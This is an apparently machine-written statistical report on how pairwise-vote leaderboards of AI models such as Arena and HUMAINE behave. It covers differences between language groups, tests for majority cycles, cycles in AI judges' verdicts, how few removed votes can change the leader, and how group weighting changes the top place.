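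A language group and a random group of equal size might still not be comparable. LMArena (2025) introduced a new interface on 27 May 2025, during the period the data cover, and several models arrived later. A language with most of its votes in one month would have a different set of models from a random group. A better control would shuffle the language labels only among votes on the same pair of models in the same week. The comparison with random groups also covers only spreads and predictions, so the 96% has no random baseline.

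### Why five rankings can cover almost any votes

In this paper, a ranking covers a vote if it gives the chosen model at least a minimum chance of winning, which appears to be 65% for the headline figures. A portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does.

This rule rewards rankings that contradict each other. If one ranking gives A a 90% chance against B and another gives B a 90% chance against A, together they cover every vote between those models, even if the voters choose at random. Rankings that put the models in random order with very large gaps between them each have a 50% chance of covering any given vote, so k such rankings cover an average of 1 − 1/2^k of the votes. Five of them would cover 96.9% on average, so the paper's headline figure is no better than what random rankings would achieve.

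The paper's other results fit this explanation. At a threshold of 50%, only the order of the models matters, and the simpler of the paper's two selection algorithms needed five rankings to cover 95% of votes, the same number that random orders would need. The other algorithm needed four. At 65%, the simpler algorithm chose rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. None is for English, by far the most common language. An English speaker's vote may match the ranking for Arabic code by chance, so a match doesn't show that the person belongs to an "Arabic code" cluster of preferences.

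The global ranking's 21% also does not show that the ranking is wrong. If model A wins 60% of votes against model B, an accurate ranking predicts 60%, so at a threshold of 65% it covers none of those votes. A fair test would assign each vote to a ranking without using the annotator's choice, for example by the language of the prompt, and would penalise overconfidence, as log loss does.

The same problem affects the paper's portfolios of AI models. Moondra and colleagues report that six selected models cover twice as many votes as the global top six. But each vote compares only two models, so they infer what the voter would think of the other 50 from the 389 rankings, giving more weight to rankings that predicted the vote. Errors in the small groups' rankings therefore affect the coverage figures. The figures for different portfolios also don't seem comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro alone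 covers 10.6% of votes in the global list but 16.2% in one of the selected portfolios.

### Taste, prompts and language quality

A real difference in how two groups vote may come from the prompts they write rather than from their preferences. Suppose everyone prefers A to B on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of other prompts. A group that asks about code half the time gives A 52.5% of its votes, while a group that asks about code a fifth of the time gives it 48%, even though members of both groups would vote the same way on the same prompts. Reweighting both groups to the same share of coding prompts removes the difference.

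Model rankings depend heavily on topic in the Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues used. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts concern programming and related subjects. None of the eight Claude models is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing and analysis. If speakers of one language ask about data more often, Claude will rank higher among them even if their tastes are the same as everyone else's.

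Comparing groups on identical prompts would be more reliable than reweighting. Arena's votes don't allow this because different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. A paid study can show both groups the same answers, as MultiPref did with experts and crowd workers.

Giving language groups translations of the same prompt doesn't isolate differences in taste, because the models' answers can also change with the language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how the political neutrality of models' answers shifts with the language of the prompt. The average pattern of ten models across languages and topics predicted that of an eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61, compared with about zero when the language labels were shuffled. Polish and English voters may therefore be judging answers that differ in content as well as language.

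Models also write some languages badly. In the Basque voting arena in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), people could judge content and language quality separately. If a model loses only on language, the voters may want the same things as everyone else. This distinction matters when claiming that Basque speakers have different preferences, or predicting whether a model with better Basque would close the gap, but it hardly matters to a company choosing a model for Basque customers.

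Another way to study taste is to measure what voters reward. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed French votes from the Compar:IA arena. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds. Comparing a few such effects between languages would need far fewer votes than comparing 52 scores. But these associations may not be causal. For example, the vocabulary result might arise because better models use more varied vocabulary.

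### What would make the language claim firm

To test convincingly whether language groups differ, researchers would balance tasks across the larger languages, fit pooled, separate and partially pooled rankings, and compare how well each predicts held-out votes. Any improvement over the pooled ranking would have to be larger than the improvement with shuffled language labels, and it would have to recur in later votes. Researchers would need a further experiment to show that taste causes the difference, perhaps with bilingual people who vote in both languages.

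Only a few languages have enough votes for this. The 23 models that Khalaf and colleagues selected have 4,842 votes in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. With cross-validation, the Polish and Russian votes would be just enough to detect typical differences of 5 points from the pooled win rates. Estimates for most of the other 112 languages would need partial pooling, which uses information from other languages.

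When Khalaf and colleagues took the four languages into account in choosing a mix of models, the worst-served language did better on held-out votes. This suggests that some of the differences between languages are real, but the mix also overfitted less in general, so language may not explain the whole improvement.

Later work has not settled the question. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (June 2026) tested whether AI judges of Arena answers needed separate calibration for each of 13 languages. Separate calibration changed the average error by no more than 5 Elo points in ten of the languages, and the one notable improvement, in Portuguese, was within sampling error. However, the test measured how well AI judges predict people's votes, and the same calibration could work in languages with different rankings.

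French may be the best language to study next. Compar:IA's July 2026 release has more than 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models, so a French ranking no longer has to depend on a small share of Arena's data. If that ranking differed from Arena's English ranking, the cause could still be differences between the two sites' users and prompts rather than language, so Arena's own French votes would be a useful check.

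## Finding a cycle in real votes and telling it from noise

Luck alone can produce a cycle. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good and each pair has an odd number of decisive votes, so one model always comes out ahead. The three majorities are then coin flips with eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are cycles, so a quarter of such vote tables would contain one. The 28 models in the original HUMAINE study make 3,276 sets of three. If all 28 were equally good, about 819 of these sets would form cycles, and the number would rarely fall outside 770 to 870.

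Real differences between models make chance cycles rarer. In this report's first example, A beats B with 57% of the vote, B beats C with 57% and A beats C with 64%. A sample from those voters would show a cycle about 9.5% of the time with 25 votes per pair, and less than 1% of the time with 99. Chance cycles are therefore most common among models that are nearly tied or that voters have rarely compared, and new models near the top of a ranking are often both.

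### Testing three models named in advance

To establish that A, B and C form a majority cycle, an analyst has to show that all three majorities are real. The analyst can test each one at the usual 5% level, which for a lead in a stated direction means a vote share about 1.64 standard errors above 50%. There is no need to correct for running three tests, because all three have to pass. If there is no cycle, at least one of the majorities is false, and a false majority passes its test at most 5% of the time.

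A cycle can be told from noise only if its weakest majority can. In the running example with three groups, A beats B with 65% of votes, B beats C with 75% and C beats A with 60%. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error is 5 points, so even C's 60% is two standard errors above 50% and the cycle passes the test. With 50 votes per pair and the same percentages, the standard error is about 7 points, and C's lead over A is too small to pass.

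The number of votes needed rises quickly as the majorities shrink:

| Source of the cycle | Majorities | Votes per pair for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups that always vote by their order | 65%, 75%, 60% | 160 |
| Three equal groups with score gaps of 2 | 59.3% each | 275 |
| A decisive group and a mild group with opposite orders | 53.2%, 53.2%, 53.5% | 2,250 |
| Three almost equal models | 51% each | 24,000 |

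### Searching for a cycle

An analyst who searches the whole table for a cycle needs a stricter threshold. The simplest method is to correct for the number of pairs rather than the number of sets of three. This works because a cycle is real if every majority in it is real. With 28 models there are 378 pairs, and a two-sided Bonferroni correction raises the required lead to about 3.8 standard errors. With 100 votes per pair, each majority in the cycle would need at least 70 votes, so the running example would fail.

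Searching only among the models that might come first lowers the lead required to tell a cycle from noise. With five models, there are ten pairs, and the required lead falls to about 2.8 standard errors. Another option is to look for cycles in one half of the votes and test the most convincing one on the other half, where the ordinary threshold applies.

### Why finding no cycle is weak evidence

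If none of these tests finds a cycle, there may be too few votes to detect one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) describes a test that instead assumes the majorities are not transitive, and rejects that assumption only if the votes rule out a violation in every set of three models.

For each set, the test measures the evidence against a cycle in each direction and uses the weaker of the two. Each majority that contradicts a cycle contributes roughly n × m² to the evidence against it, where n is the number of votes on the pair and m is the margin. In the first example, A's lead over C is the only evidence against the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A". With 100 votes per pair, it contributes about 100 × 0.28² = 7.8. The leads of A over B and B over C are the evidence against the opposite cycle and together contribute about 3.9. This weaker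 figure is below the 5% threshold of 4.23, so 100 votes per pair are not quite enough to confirm the ranking. At the same percentages, 110 votes per pair would be enough.

The threshold stays the same regardless of the number of models, because every set of three has to pass. An earlier test with the same aim assumed that no pair was close to a tie, and in Toyoda's simulations its error rate rose well above 5% when that assumption failed. The new test allows ties, but it can't confirm transitivity among three models that are all nearly tied. It also requires the same number of votes on every pair, so it can't yet be used on Arena's data.

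### Testing the whole table at once

A broader test asks whether Bradley-Terry scores fit the table at all. The analyst fits the votes twice, once with Bradley-Terry and once with a separate win rate for each pair, and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. If Bradley-Terry is right, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus the number of free scores:

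m(m − 1)/2 − (m − 1) = (m − 1)(m − 2)/2

Here m is the number of models, so three models give 1 degree of freedom and 28 give 351. If voters never compared some pairs, the analyst counts only the pairs they did compare. The approximation is poor when pairs have few votes, and it's then better to simulate votes from the fitted scores many times and see how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

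In the running example with 100 votes per pair, the best Bradley-Terry scores predict that A beats B 48% of the time, B beats C 58% and C beats A 43%. The statistic is 34.6, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. At the same observed percentages, 12 votes per pair would be enough to reject Bradley-Terry, but C's 60% win rate against A would need 68 votes to pass its own test. Rejecting Bradley-Terry can therefore take far fewer votes than establishing a cycle.

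An older method, published in 1940 by the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, counts the cyclic sets of three and checks whether there are too many. It's easy to explain, but it ignores the size of each majority. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping circular patterns. Their test of fit detected the circularity 82% of the time, while the Kendall-Smith count detected it 8% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. The simulated outcomes were numerical scores, like the points difference in a match, so the exact figures won't carry over to votes.

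Including every pair can also hide a circular pattern. When Singh and Davidov simulated a table in which a few pairs had 20 comparisons and most had two or three, a test of all pairs detected a small circular pattern only 11% of the time. Testing only the well-covered pairs raised the detection rate to almost 70%, because the pattern was among those pairs.

### A poor fit need not mean a cycle

Bradley-Terry also assumes that rating gaps add up, so it can fit badly even when the votes contain no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two results imply that A beats C only 57% of the time, so with enough votes the test of fit would reject the scores.

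Limited attention could make tables like this common, as Xing (2026) argues in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Voters can miss a difference that takes effort to check, such as a subtle factual error, so the votes between two models can split close to 50–50 even if one model is much better.

Singh and Davidov's analysis of American basketball shows how easily researchers can go from a poor fit to a claim about cycles. In all nine seasons they studied, their test rejected the hypothesis that a single set of team scores explains the results. They then labeled 12 of the 30 teams in the 2023–24 season as cyclical, based on any three teams whose raw results formed a loop, with a tie counting in either direction. Teams meet only a few times a season, so many of those loops could be due to chance.

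### Splitting votes into a ranking part and a circular part

A table's log-odds show how much of it a ranking can represent. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which under Bradley-Terry equals the difference between two scores. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, these differences must add up to zero. In the running example they add up to 2.123. Giving each pair a third of that total separates the circular part from the rest:

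| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 0.619 | −0.089 | 0.708 |
| B over C | 75% | 1.099 | 0.391 | 0.708 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.405 | −0.302 | 0.708 |

The ranking part scores B at 0.391, A at 0.302 and C at 0, which puts them in the order B, A, C. With the circular part alone, each model would beat the next one in the cycle with 67% of the votes. The circular part accounts for 86% of the sum of the squared log-odds, so the ranking captures only a small part of these voters' preferences.

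A majority cycle exists only if the circular part is larger than every ranking gap it opposes. Here the circular part is 0.708, well above the opposing gaps of 0.089 and 0.302. In the example with win rates of 55%, 52% and 90%, the circular part is 0.639 and makes up a quarter of the squared log-odds. But it is smaller than the gaps it opposes, 0.839 and 0.719, so it can't reverse either majority.

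With more models, the analyst uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. Whatever remains is the circular part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the same split into a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer during training. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by 1.23% for one small model. This is weak evidence of circular preferences, since the extra parameters could help in other ways.

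### What tests of Arena votes have found

Lanctot and colleagues found a cycle in a July 2023 release of 33,000 early Arena votes on 20 models. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat chatglm-6b by 20 votes, chatglm-6b beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy by 2, and gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2. A two-vote lead can never be significant, because even a 2–0 result in a given model's favour happens a quarter of the time between equal models. If two people had voted the other way between chatglm and gpt4all, gpt4all would have beaten the other eight models in the bottom nine, and the cycle would have disappeared.

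The top of the same table was transitive. GPT-4 beat every other model. Claude, Claude Instant, Guanaco-33B and GPT-3.5 Turbo came next, in that order, and each beat every model below it. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) likewise found that GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among the models it selected from these votes, even though those models didn't form a perfect order.

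The strongest evidence against a single set of scores comes from Xing, who used a later release of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from Bradley-Terry scores (p = 0.008). The test of fit had a similar result, with a statistic of 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom.

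Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06, and also including pairs with fewer votes made it insignificant. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a circular share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.088).

Even if the misfit is real, it's small. Xing estimates it at 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise, which is about what would result if the fitted win rates were typically wrong by 2 percentage points. Bakshi and colleagues likewise found that more flexible models hardly improve predictions of Arena votes. Errors of 2 points could reverse a near-tie, but not a clear lead. Xing doesn't identify a majority cycle, and the 74 pairs are only 15% of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models, too few to test most sets of three models for a cycle. Different mixes of voters or prompts on different pairs could also have caused the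 misfit.

As of December 2026, there is therefore still no strong evidence of a majority cycle among leading AI models, though cycles may exist. HUMAINE had about 40 decisive votes per pair by June 2026, and with so few votes, even a cycle named in advance would need majorities of 65% to be convincing. At the top of Arena's list, where leads are close to 51%, a convincing test would take about 24,000 votes on each of three pairs. A cycle that weak would matter little to most users, since whichever model was ranked first, only about 51% of voters would prefer the model that beat it.

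### Cycles from a single AI judge

Cycles are much easier to find in the verdicts of AI judges, but they are usually of a different kind. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked one judge at a time to compare three models' answers to the same prompt, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were cyclic on 21–23% of prompts whichever models it compared, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

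These cycles mostly cancelled out over many prompts. When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts for 20 models, they found no cycle between models. A few appeared when they showed the judge each pair of answers only once, in a random order, so part of the problem was the judge's bias towards an answer's position. The sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, so ranking models by their win rate against one fixed opponent gave different orders for different opponents. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Arena's ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%.

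Cycle rates vary widely among other judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), AI judges compared solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and chess, and 2–11% of sets of three solutions were cyclic. The tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges. All of these judges are older than today's leading models.

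Random errors can produce rates like these even when a judge's preferences aren't circular. If a judge has a consistent order but independently gets each pair wrong with probability e, the verdicts comparing any three items form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). Error rates of 5%, 14% and 19% would produce the three figures in *LFQA-HP-1M*. To tell random errors from a stable cycle, a researcher has to ask the judge about the same pairs many times.

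### Finding hidden orderings without group labels

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) studies language models' own preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young repeatedly asked seven models to choose between items in four sets of 50: jokes, characters in dilemmas about a runaway car, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They asked about every pair in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies were too large for one ordering with random noise to explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

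They then fitted a mixture of hidden orderings. The statistical model assumes that each answer comes from one of several sets of Bradley-Terry scores, or sometimes from a coin flip:

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)/(1 + exp(−(s_ik − s_jk)))]

Here π_k is the share of answers that come from ordering k, α_k is the chance that such an answer is a coin flip, and s_ik is item i's score in that ordering. The fit estimates all of these together, allowing up to five orderings, with a prior that favours fewer. The answers don't need group labels, because the win rates across many pairs limit which combinations of orderings are possible.

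This works only with enough items. Three models have three win rates, but two orderings have five unknowns even without coin flips (two free scores each and a share), so many different mixtures would reproduce the running example exactly. To have at least as many win rates as unknowns, two orderings need at least five models and three orderings need at least seven. With 50 items, there are 1,225 win rates for about 254 unknowns. Even so, in simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Results near the limit of five, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.9 effective orderings on the car dilemmas, are therefore unreliable.

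The researchers also fitted orderings to human votes on the car dilemmas. About 59% of the votes came from an ordering that protected children and pregnant women, 26% from one that protected high-status people such as doctors and executives, and 15% from a third with no clear interpretation. One overall ranking would hide this split, but the split wouldn't necessarily produce a cycle, because if everyone followed their ordering strictly, the 59% would win every majority vote.

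To check for overfitting, the researchers held out all the answers on some pairs and predicted them from the answers on the other pairs. The mixture usually matched or beat a single set of scores, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas. But better predictions don't show that each ordering represents a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in another, which looks like confusion about a fact. The researchers acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent check on the orderings.

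For human votes on AI models, it would be better to assign each person one ordering than to draw a new one for each vote. This requires linking each person's votes, which is another reason to keep a random code for each voter. The analyst could then compare the hidden groups with recorded traits such as language or occupation, and check whether the same groups reappear in new votes.

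## Measuring how easily the top places change

A model can lose first place for several unrelated reasons. A new sample of votes might favour its rival, or its lead might depend on a handful of unusual votes. The mix of voters might shift, and voters and models both change over time. Deliberate vote manipulation, the subject of *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), is another cause. A ranking can be robust to one of these and sensitive to the others, so an analyst should check them separately.

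### Sampling error

To measure sampling error, the analyst can use the bootstrap again and record which model ranks first in each resample. After 1,000 resamples, each model's share of first places shows how secure the lead is.

In the running example, if every pair meets equally often, B ranks first under Bradley-Terry because its win rates add up to 110% (35% + 75%), while A's add up to 105% (65% + 40%). A would finish ahead of B in about 9% of new samples with 1,000 votes per pair, and in about a third with 100.

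The share of resamples in which each model comes first can be more informative than its rank spread. In Arena's text ranking of mid-November 2026, the rank spreads allow any of the top three models to be first. But if the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal, the first model would lead in about 76% of resamples, the second in 24% and the third in well under 1%. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) favours intervals for ranks over intervals for scores. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those confidently in the top K, those confidently outside it, and those that can't be confidently placed in either group.

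Resampling should keep each person's votes together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed an Arena log that has a scrambled identifier for each voter. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes they studied. Votes from the same week can also be correlated. Allowing for this more than doubled the standard error of their main estimate, a trend in how often voters reject both answers. When many votes share a few prompts, the analyst can resample whole prompts, as *OSCAR* (2026) does with a set of 80 prompts.

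### Finding the most influential votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. As MIT News explains, they were concerned because people who choose the top model expect its lead to carry over to their own, slightly different use. That may not happen if the lead depends on a few votes.

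Nobody can try every set, because there are about 5 × 10²¹ ways to choose just five votes from 57,477. The method instead fits Bradley-Terry once and estimates what removing each vote would do. In the notation of Oyarhoseini and colleagues, removing vote n changes the scores by approximately

−(y_n − p_n) H⁻¹ x_n

Here y_n is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p_n is the fitted chance that it would win. The vector x_n has +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The matrix H measures how precisely all the votes together determine the scores. Surprising results change the scores most. For example, if a model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

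The method then removes the votes that most support the leader's advantage over a rival, refits the scores and checks whether the order has changed. It starts with the closest rivals. For the top five, it does the same with pairs of models in which one is in the top five and the other is outside it. The refit confirms every change the method reports. However, the method can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the order, so each count below is an upper limit on the minimum number of removals needed.

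| Data | Judge | Removals that change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
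| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from the Chatbot Arena data swapped the ranks of two preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a far weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. GPT-5.1 rated the GPT-4 answers as clearly better, but that doesn't justify deleting the votes. A model that beats a weak rival 95% of the time still loses one vote in 20, and removing only its losses would overrate it.

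### Why a worst-case removal differs from random error

Suppose model A beats model B by 510 votes to 490. Removing 21 of A's votes puts B ahead, but removing 21 votes at random takes about as many from B as from A, so A keeps a lead of about 20.

With two models, reversing a lead of L votes takes L + 1 targeted removals. Chance typically produces a difference of about √n votes out of n, so a lead is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least about 2√n. With 1,000 votes, that threshold is 63, so A's lead of 20 could easily be luck. With 20,000 votes and the same percentages, A leads by 400, well above the threshold of 283. That lead is almost certainly real, but removing 401 votes, about 2% of the total, would still reverse it.

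It's therefore better to compare the number of removals with √n than with n. The percentages in the table also depend on how many models the votes are spread across. The average model took part in only about 1,800 of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, so two votes are about 0.1% of one model's record. The lead in the tennis data is weak despite the 2.16% figure, because six results can reverse it and each player had only about 56 matches.

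Huang and colleagues also ran 100 trials on each dataset, each removing a random 1% of the votes. The leader stayed first in every trial on every dataset except Chatbot Arena's human votes, where it stayed first in 77. For the leader to change that often, its lead must have been less than a tenth of its standard error. The votes therefore provided almost no evidence about which GPT-4 version people preferred, which an ordinary confidence interval would also have shown.

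Near-ties explain much of the fragility. Taking out all votes on the second-placed model raised the number of removals needed to change the leader from two to 38. Taking out the second- to fifth-placed models raised it to 63. Using confidence intervals doesn't completely solve the problem, because 29 removals were enough to change which models were statistically tied for first. That set also has a cut-off, so a model just outside it can enter after a small change.

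The researchers suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and carefully designed questions. But it has only six models, which leaves less room for near-ties and gives each model a larger share of the votes. The AI-judged version had no human experts, yet changing its top places still required removing a much larger share of the votes than in any of the arenas.

### Adding votes, reversing them and removing models

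Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to other changes in the data. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, they could change the leader by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. Reversals are more efficient than removals because each one takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. On MT-Bench, 46 reversals had the same effect as 92 removals, and on Vision Arena, 25 had the same effect as 50.

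Their search doesn't always find the smallest set. It needed 179 removals on WebDev Arena, where Huang and colleagues had found that 18 were enough. Analysts should therefore try more than one search method before calling a ranking robust.

The researchers also used a stricter test, in which a swap counts only if the rising model's confidence interval is entirely above the other model's. They applied it at one chosen place in each list. Around 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, two removals reversed the order of the scores, but the stricter test required 19. On average, the stricter test required 13 times as many changes.

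The list as a whole was much more stable than its individual places. The 30 most damaging reversals found lowered Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order.

Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Without the most influential model, which appeared in 6.2% of the Chatbot Arena votes, 28 others changed rank, one by ten places. Some of these changes are noise among near-ties, but removing a model can change the ranking even without noise. In the running example, B is first with all three models included. If the platform retires C, only the votes between A and B remain, and A takes first place because it wins 65% of them. Before retiring a model, a platform can refit the ranking without it to see what would change.

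### Switch points in the group mix

The leader can also change because the mix of voters changes, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. A switch point is the group share at which two models change places. In the earlier example with two age groups, A won 70% of younger people's votes against B and 37.5% of older people's. If w is the share of younger voters, the models tie when

0.70w + 0.375(1 − w) = 0.5,

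which gives w = 38.5%. Below that share, B leads. With 600 younger and 400 older votes, the 95% interval for the switch point runs from about 28% to 48%, so a population with 40% younger voters is too close to call.

For three or more models, the analyst first adds up each model's win rates against all the others within each group. In the running example, where everyone votes strictly by their group's order, the totals are:

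| Group | A | B | C | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-first | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B-first | 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| C-first | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Weighting these totals by the current group shares gives B 1.10, A 1.05 and C 0.85. If y is the share of B-first voters, B's lead over A is 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1. A therefore takes the lead if the B-first share falls from 35% to below one third (33.3%), regardless of which other group grows.

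The analyst can repeat this for every group and every pair of models. The next table changes one group's share at a time and keeps the other two in their current proportions:

| Group that changes | Share now | A is first | B is first | C is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-first | 40% | Above 42.9% | 20.0–42.9% | Below 20.0% |
| B-first | 35% | Below 33.3% | Above 33.3% | Never |
| C-first | 25% | 28.6–37.5% | Below 28.6% | Above 37.5% |

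When the B-first share falls from 35% to 33%, majorities still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The leader changes only because of how Bradley-Terry weighs those results. The 33.3% threshold also stays the same if voters are uncertain, provided each group follows Bradley-Terry with equal gaps between neighbouring models. This is because each group's middle model then has a total of exactly 1, halfway between the other two.

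A survey of 1,000 people would estimate the B-first share only to within about 3 points, so telling 35% from 33.3% would take more people, about 3,100. When the group shares are known, as they often are for age or country, the main uncertainty is in the win rates, and resampling the votes gives an interval for each switch point.

A publisher can print the nearest switch point next to the ranking, for example "B is first at the current 35% of B-first voters; A is first below 33.3%". It should also publish the win rates by group so that readers can enter the shares for their own population. If some pairs of models are compared more often than others, adding up win rates no longer gives the Bradley-Terry order, and the analyst must refit the scores for each set of shares. Publishers who would rather not depend on one mix of groups can use a lottery over several models to guard against changes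 in the top place.

The same calculation works for types of prompt. The top model leads by 7 points in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, but by only 1 point in its ranking for software and IT prompts, which make up a third of the votes.

### New models and changing voters

Much of the movement at the top comes from new models. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking with 1,507 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 1,504, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings. By mid-November, IT之家 reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on its debut. On 22 November the three Claude models were lower in the ranking but still in the same order, with 1,504, 1,503 and 1,502 points.

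To separate the effect of new models from changes in preference, the analyst can compare only the models that appear in both periods. The analyst should also fit each period's votes separately. *Leaderboard Hacking* points out that Bradley-Terry gives old and new votes equal weight, so a recent change in taste may hardly show in a ranking based on years of votes.

Chen and colleagues tested whether voters had changed, using a log of 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They focused on 1.26 million votes comparing models whose versions never changed, such as dated releases of GPT-4. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

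The share rose by 1.90 points a month among identifiers active for at least a month, so the change wasn't only due to new people joining. Newcomers who arrived later were also stricter on their first recorded vote. Harder prompts could explain part of the rise, but the trend was still about 1.6 points a month after the researchers adjusted for language, subject and difficulty. They couldn't check the prompts because the log doesn't contain the text.

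Rising standards mainly affected how satisfied people were, not which model they preferred. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won 66.5% of the decisive votes on average, with no trend over time. The 95% interval for the change in this share over seven months was −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. The share fell during 2023, but the early months had few votes and few models.

However, this doesn't prove that the top places were stable. A change of 1.9 points corresponds to about 15 Elo points for a typical pair in the study, more than the current gap between Arena's first and second models. Changes in opposite directions for different pairs could cancel out in the average. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising.

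Stricter voters can also affect the scores indirectly if the fit counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%. Its win rate drops from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, even though people who choose a winner still choose the stronger model two thirds of the time. A strong model that joined late could therefore look weaker than an equally good one that had most of its wins earlier. The effect was probably small in this log, since ratings with and without ties had a correlation of 0.999.

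A platform can monitor changes in voters' standards, and in their preferences or prompts, by keeping some unchanged models in its comparisons. Each month, it would record how often voters reject both answers and how often the stronger model wins when voters pick a winner. It can use the first figure to correct for changing standards. Seventeen of 18 unchanged models appeared to be getting worse, but subtracting the monthly changes seen in other models' pairs cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If the second figure changes for a particular pair, preferences or prompts have probably shifted, and the platform should consider giving older votes less weight.

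## Producing one ranking when groups disagree

A publisher who wants a single ranking has to decide how much weight to give each group and which voting rule to use to convert win rates into a ranking. In the running example of A-first, B-first and C-first voters, either decision can change which model comes first.

### How much each group should count

Post-stratification works with any set of group shares, and the next table compares four. The top row has the shares used so far. The shares for the population and for expected users are invented.

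| Weights | A-first, B-first, C-first | A over B | B over C | C over A | Most total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 40%, 35%, 25% | 65% | 75% | 60% | B |
| Population | 30%, 30%, 40% | 70% | 60% | 70% | C |
| Expected users | 55%, 25%, 20% | 75% | 80% | 45% | A |
| Equal | A third each | 67% | 67% | 67% | Three-way tie |

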